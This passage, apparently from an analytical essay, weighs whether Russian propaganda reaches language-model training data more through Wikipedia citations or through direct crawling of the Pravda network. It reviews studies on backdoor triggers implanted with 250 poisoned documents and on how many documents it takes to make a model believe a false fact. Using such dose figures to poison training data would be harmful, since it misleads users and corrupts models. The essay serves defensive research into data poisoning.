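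This objection only applies to training. A chatbot that searches the web answers from a few pages, so one bad page can be enough.

### The break-even calculation

The formula for effective exposures can test the comparison between Wikipedia and the Pravda sites. GPT-3 made about 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 0.44 over filtered web pages. Suppose every Pravda link on English Wikipedia stands for one false claim. With GPT-3's mix, those claims would count for as much as:

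> 133 claims × (3.4 ÷ 0.44) ≈ 1,030 ordinary web pages

The direct route matches that if this share of the crawled Pravda pages gets through the filters:

> 1,030 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 2.6%

The indirect route, through Wikipedia, supplies more pages than direct crawling only if filtering keeps fewer than about 2.6% of the Pravda network's pages. Nobody has measured the actual share. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text, and at that rate 3,600 Pravda pages would remain, three and a half times the Wikipedia total. The classifier would probably keep a smaller share of the network's pages, but it would have to keep them at less than a third of the average rate for Wikipedia to supply more.

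GPT-3's mix also flatters Wikipedia. The table repeats the calculation with the other published mixes.

| Mix | Wikipedia passes per pass over web text | The 133 claims, counted in web pages | Break-even survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 7.7 | 1,030 | 2.6% |
| The Pile, 2021 | 3 | 400 | 1.0% |
| LLaMA, 2023 | 2.45 | 330 | 0.8% |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 1.2 | 160 | 0.4% |
| Soofi S, 2026 (planned, against its best web pages) | 1.7 | 220 | 0.6% |

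With Olmo 3's mix, the direct route wins if just one crawled Pravda page in 250 survives.

### What is wrong with the sum

The count of 133 links may overstate or understate the number of false claims, because a link doesn't always support a false claim and an editor can repeat a Pravda story without linking to it. The 40,000 pages aren't all false, since many must be routine TASS items.

The two counts also come from different dates. The Wikipedia count is from early 2025 and the page count is from November 2025, after a period of extremely fast growth in the number of pages. In November 2024, Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site. If most of the Wikipedia links already existed by then, a model trained on the web at that time would have got more from Wikipedia even if every Pravda page had been kept, by 28 to 1 with GPT-3's mix and about 4 to 1 with Olmo 3's.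 A year later, the balance had probably reversed. Which route contributes more therefore depends heavily on when a developer collects its data, and recent trends favour direct crawling.

Other sites besides Wikipedia also act as intermediaries. ISD judged that about 245 of the 303 English-language pages it read cited a Pravda article as a credible source. Adding all of them as ordinary web pages raises the first break-even rate from 2.6% to 3.2%. Including them all favors the thesis, since most belong to commentary sites that few people would call trusted, but the total leaves out any other citing pages on the same sites because ISD read only one page per site.

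Wikipedia's contribution is tiny by comparison once overt state media is included. The 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets that passed FineWeb's basic cleaning outnumber Wikipedia's 1,030 by about 8,000 to one. Many of those pages are repeats or harmless, and nobody has counted the Wikipedia sentences that rest directly on RT or TASS, but correcting for these would have to change the numbers enormously to close the gap.

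The worst flaw is that the sum adds together pages about unrelated subjects. A model learns about Karsmunde's wells mostly from text about those wells, and 40,000 articles about other things have little effect on what it learns. It makes more sense to do the calculation separately for each claim and to include the pages that deny it.

### One obscure claim and one famous one

In the Karsmunde example, the network's 90 pages gave 0.3 exposures and the Wikipedia sentence gave 5. With Olmo 3's ratio, the sentence gives only 1.2. Suppose the regional water authority has also published a notice that the water is safe, and a model trains on the notice once.

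The famous claim is the Kremlin's assertion that the killings of civilians in Bucha in 2022 were staged. Suppose, using invented counts, that 20,000 surviving pages repeat this as true, 60,000 contradict it, and one careless sentence in an obscure Wikipedia entry also repeats it.

| | Karsmunde's wells | Bucha |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures from propaganda sites | 0.3 | 20,000 |
| Exposures from one Wikipedia sentence | 1.2 to 5 | 1.2 to 5 |
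| Exposures to text that denies the claim | 1 | 60,000 |
| False share without Wikipedia | 23% | 25% |
| False share with Wikipedia | 60% to 84% | 25% |

The sentence raises the claim's share from a small minority to a clear majority for Karsmunde, but only from 25% to 25.005% at most for Bucha. To make the Bucha claim as common as the denials, propagandists would need about 8,000 false Wikipedia sentences at five passes each, and volunteers would have to miss all of them.

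The Karsmunde result depends on uncertain assumptions about crawling and filtering. If the crawler copied one page in 16, as the crude estimate for the Pravda network suggested, and filters kept 30% of news pages, the 90 pages would give 1.7 exposures. That is more than the Wikipedia sentence gives with Olmo 3's ratio, although deduplication would lower the number. Either way, the model trains on only a few sentences about the wells and may learn nothing from them.

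### What 250 documents can do

People who worry about small volumes often cite an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. DFRLab summarises it as finding that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise the answers of "very large" and "highly capable" models. But the experiment implanted something much narrower than a false belief.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted a model that writes normally until the trigger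 appears in the prompt and then produces gibberish.

Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than twenty times smaller, but the effect was no weaker. In a second experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of their percentage.

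So it isn't safe to dismiss a text because it is a tiny fraction of the corpus. But a trigger has an advantage over a disputed claim, because the phrase presumably appears only in the poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it. Another 200 billion tokens of clean data wouldn't include any examples of the trigger followed by sensible text. A false claim about Bucha competes with accurate reports, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them.

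Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger. They did not test whether triggers planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. Their 13-billion-parameter model is also small compared with the 405-billion-parameter Llama that DFRLab tested.

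### When the training data contains both versions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what a model learns when its data contains a true version and a false one. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He then measured how the model divided its probability:

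> share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + P(wrong answer 1) + P(wrong answer 2) + …)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% against random errors but 49% against a consistent false rule, and models with up to 3 billion parameters scored between 49% and 51% against that rule. The models therefore scored slightly above chance only when the errors were erratic.

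The model then prefers the more common version. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov similarly trained models on equal shares of true Wikipedia paragraphs and copies in which he had changed names consistently, for example replacing every "France" with "Japan", and they preferred the true paragraph no more than half the time.

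A propaganda network that repeats one story word for word has an advantage over a campaign that offers ten incompatible explanations of the same event. The same advantage applies when a Wikipedia entry, a press release and a newspaper all pass on the same claim.

This is one researcher's work with small models and mostly artificial data, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. Correct answers also had a modest lead (about 56%) with one of his corpora that contained a single false rule, and he can't explain why.

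Writing style may also affect a source's influence. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal writing with few spelling errors and tend to favor it. The effect was stronger in larger models. This would give a Wikipedia sentence somewhat more weight than its page count alone would, at least against a badly translated Telegram post. The advantage would be small against RT, which also writes formally.

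### Overwriting what a model already knows

Models in use have already learned a good deal about famous subjects. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied how further pretraining on falsehoods changes that knowledge. They trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a corpus made up entirely of statements about 52 facts, such as the name of the object that hockey players hit. The statements were written in several styles, and some were false ("ball" instead of "puck"). The poison ratio is the share of statements in this corpus that were false.

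| Poison ratio | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% to 9% |
| 0.5 | 27% to 33% |
| 0.9 or 1 | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract puts the figure of over 55% on ratios from 50% upwards, but the results support it only from 90%.

At a ratio of 0.5, Qwen gave the false version in less than a third of its answers, whereas Krestnikov's models split their probability about evenly. This is probably because the correct answers had already appeared many times in Qwen's original pretraining data. If so, a claim's share has to be calculated from everything the model has trained on about the subject, and a new wave of propaganda about a famous event starts with a small share.

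The experiment can't show whether the share of text on a claim matters more than the share of the whole corpus, because the two shares were equal. Well-known, concrete facts also shifted more than specialised ones with the same amount of exposure, which is some evidence against the idea that obscure subjects are easier to corrupt.

### How many documents a false fact needs

Slocum and colleagues ran tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and needed 2,000 to 10,000 to implant a false fact. At about 500 tokens each, that is 1 to 5 million tokens for one claim. Waight and colleagues measured a large shift in political answers after 6,400 scripted articles, which is within the same range of documents.

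The number of documents needed to make a model believe a false claim depends on how plausible the claim already seems to it. By 10,000 documents, models firmly believed claims that were merely inaccurate, such as one about how Roman concrete repairs itself, while belief in absurd claims was still rising at 40,000. The probability the model gave the false claim before this training predicted fairly well how strongly it would come to believe it (r² was close to 0.6 on most tests, where 1 is perfect prediction). This fits the idea that a false claim has to overcome the text already supporting the true one.

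If a claim is believable, repeated training on a trusted source could partly replace training on extra pages, as the thesis requires. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer different documents, each repeated more often, models adopted the more plausible facts just as well. On one absurd claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

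The five exposures in the Karsmunde example are few compared with these doses, but the doses don't apply directly to that case. The researchers trained finished models on sets of documents in which half concerned a single false claim, a far higher concentration than in any real corpus, which should make the claim easier to learn. But they were usually trying to overturn something the model already knew, which should make it harder. Nobody knows how these two effects balance for an unknown town in ordinary pretraining.

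Experiments on memorisation give a better idea of what happens in pretraining. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, made-up biographies and other texts between 1 and 256 times each. How well a model memorised a text depended on its frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was memorised better in the smaller corpus than in the larger one. Models could also forget text that appeared in only one phase of training.

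This seems to contradict what Souly and colleagues found. A plausible explanation is that their 250 documents all taught one simple rule and so reinforced each other, whereas each biography has its own details, which the model must store alongside everything else. A claim about Karsmunde's wells is much more like a biography. If that explanation is correct, the sceptic is partly right, and a claim that appears five times among trillions of tokens may leave hardly any trace.

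The belief rates in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) don't indicate how many web pages it takes to implant a claim. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever fact a special tag in the prompt contained, then tested it on facts that weren't in the training documents. The belief rate was 0.28 with 100 documents per fact and 0.32 with 500. For one document, the text gives 0.08, but the table gives 0.21 and assigns 0.08 to the untrained model.

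### Share of the claim and share of the corpus

These results are consistent if the number of exposures determines whether a model learns anything about a subject, and the false share of those exposures determines which version it learns. The subject's share of the whole corpus would then matter mainly because unrelated text can drown out a rare fact. This is an inference, since no experiment seems to have varied the two shares separately. Researchers could do so with the method of Wei and colleagues, by inserting true and false biographies of the same invented people in different proportions and then repeating the run with more unrelated text.

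On this view, the thesis works best for moderately obscure subjects. The wells of Karsmunde may be too obscure for a model to learn about at all. A regional politician or a minor battle might have a Wikipedia entry that dozens of other sites quote or summarise, but little independent reporting. A false sentence in that entry could then be the source of most of the text on a question that the model does learn to answer. None of the studies shows how many subjects are like this.

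DFRLab makes a similar argument about direct crawling. It says RT's biolabs articles are dangerous partly because there is little non-Russian reporting on the subject, though it counts neither the articles nor the other reporting. Where other reporting is that scarce, RT can fill the gap without an intermediary.

For famous claims, losing true text can matter far more than anything on Wikipedia. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with high factual ratings blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. Suppose all the pages denying the false Bucha claim came from the first group, all the false pages came from the second, and each group lost pages at those rates. The denials would fall from 60,000 to about 26,800 and the false pages from 20,000 to about 19,300, so the false share would rise from 25% to 42%. This calculation is crude, but no realistic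 number of Wikipedia edits would move the share as much.

Censorship works the same way. If 300 of 400 Russian pages about a battle contradict the official account and the authorities get 250 of them removed, the share of pages supporting the official account rises from 25% to 67% without any new propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues cite this as a reason to filter Russian more strictly than other languages.

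Low volumes are more dangerous in small languages, but this does little to show that intermediaries matter more than direct crawling, because outlets labelled as state-controlled can supply so much of the text directly. They account for about 10% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and presumably a larger share of those on politics. A false entry in a small-language Wikipedia could also have a large effect where little other text exists, but nobody has measured this.

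Such an entry may also have less effect in other languages. After training on English falsehoods, the models that Churina and colleagues studied gave fewer correct answers in Russian too, but they repeated the planted falsehood less often than in English and gave unclear answers more often. This matters because most of the Wikipedia links are on the Russian and Ukrainian editions.
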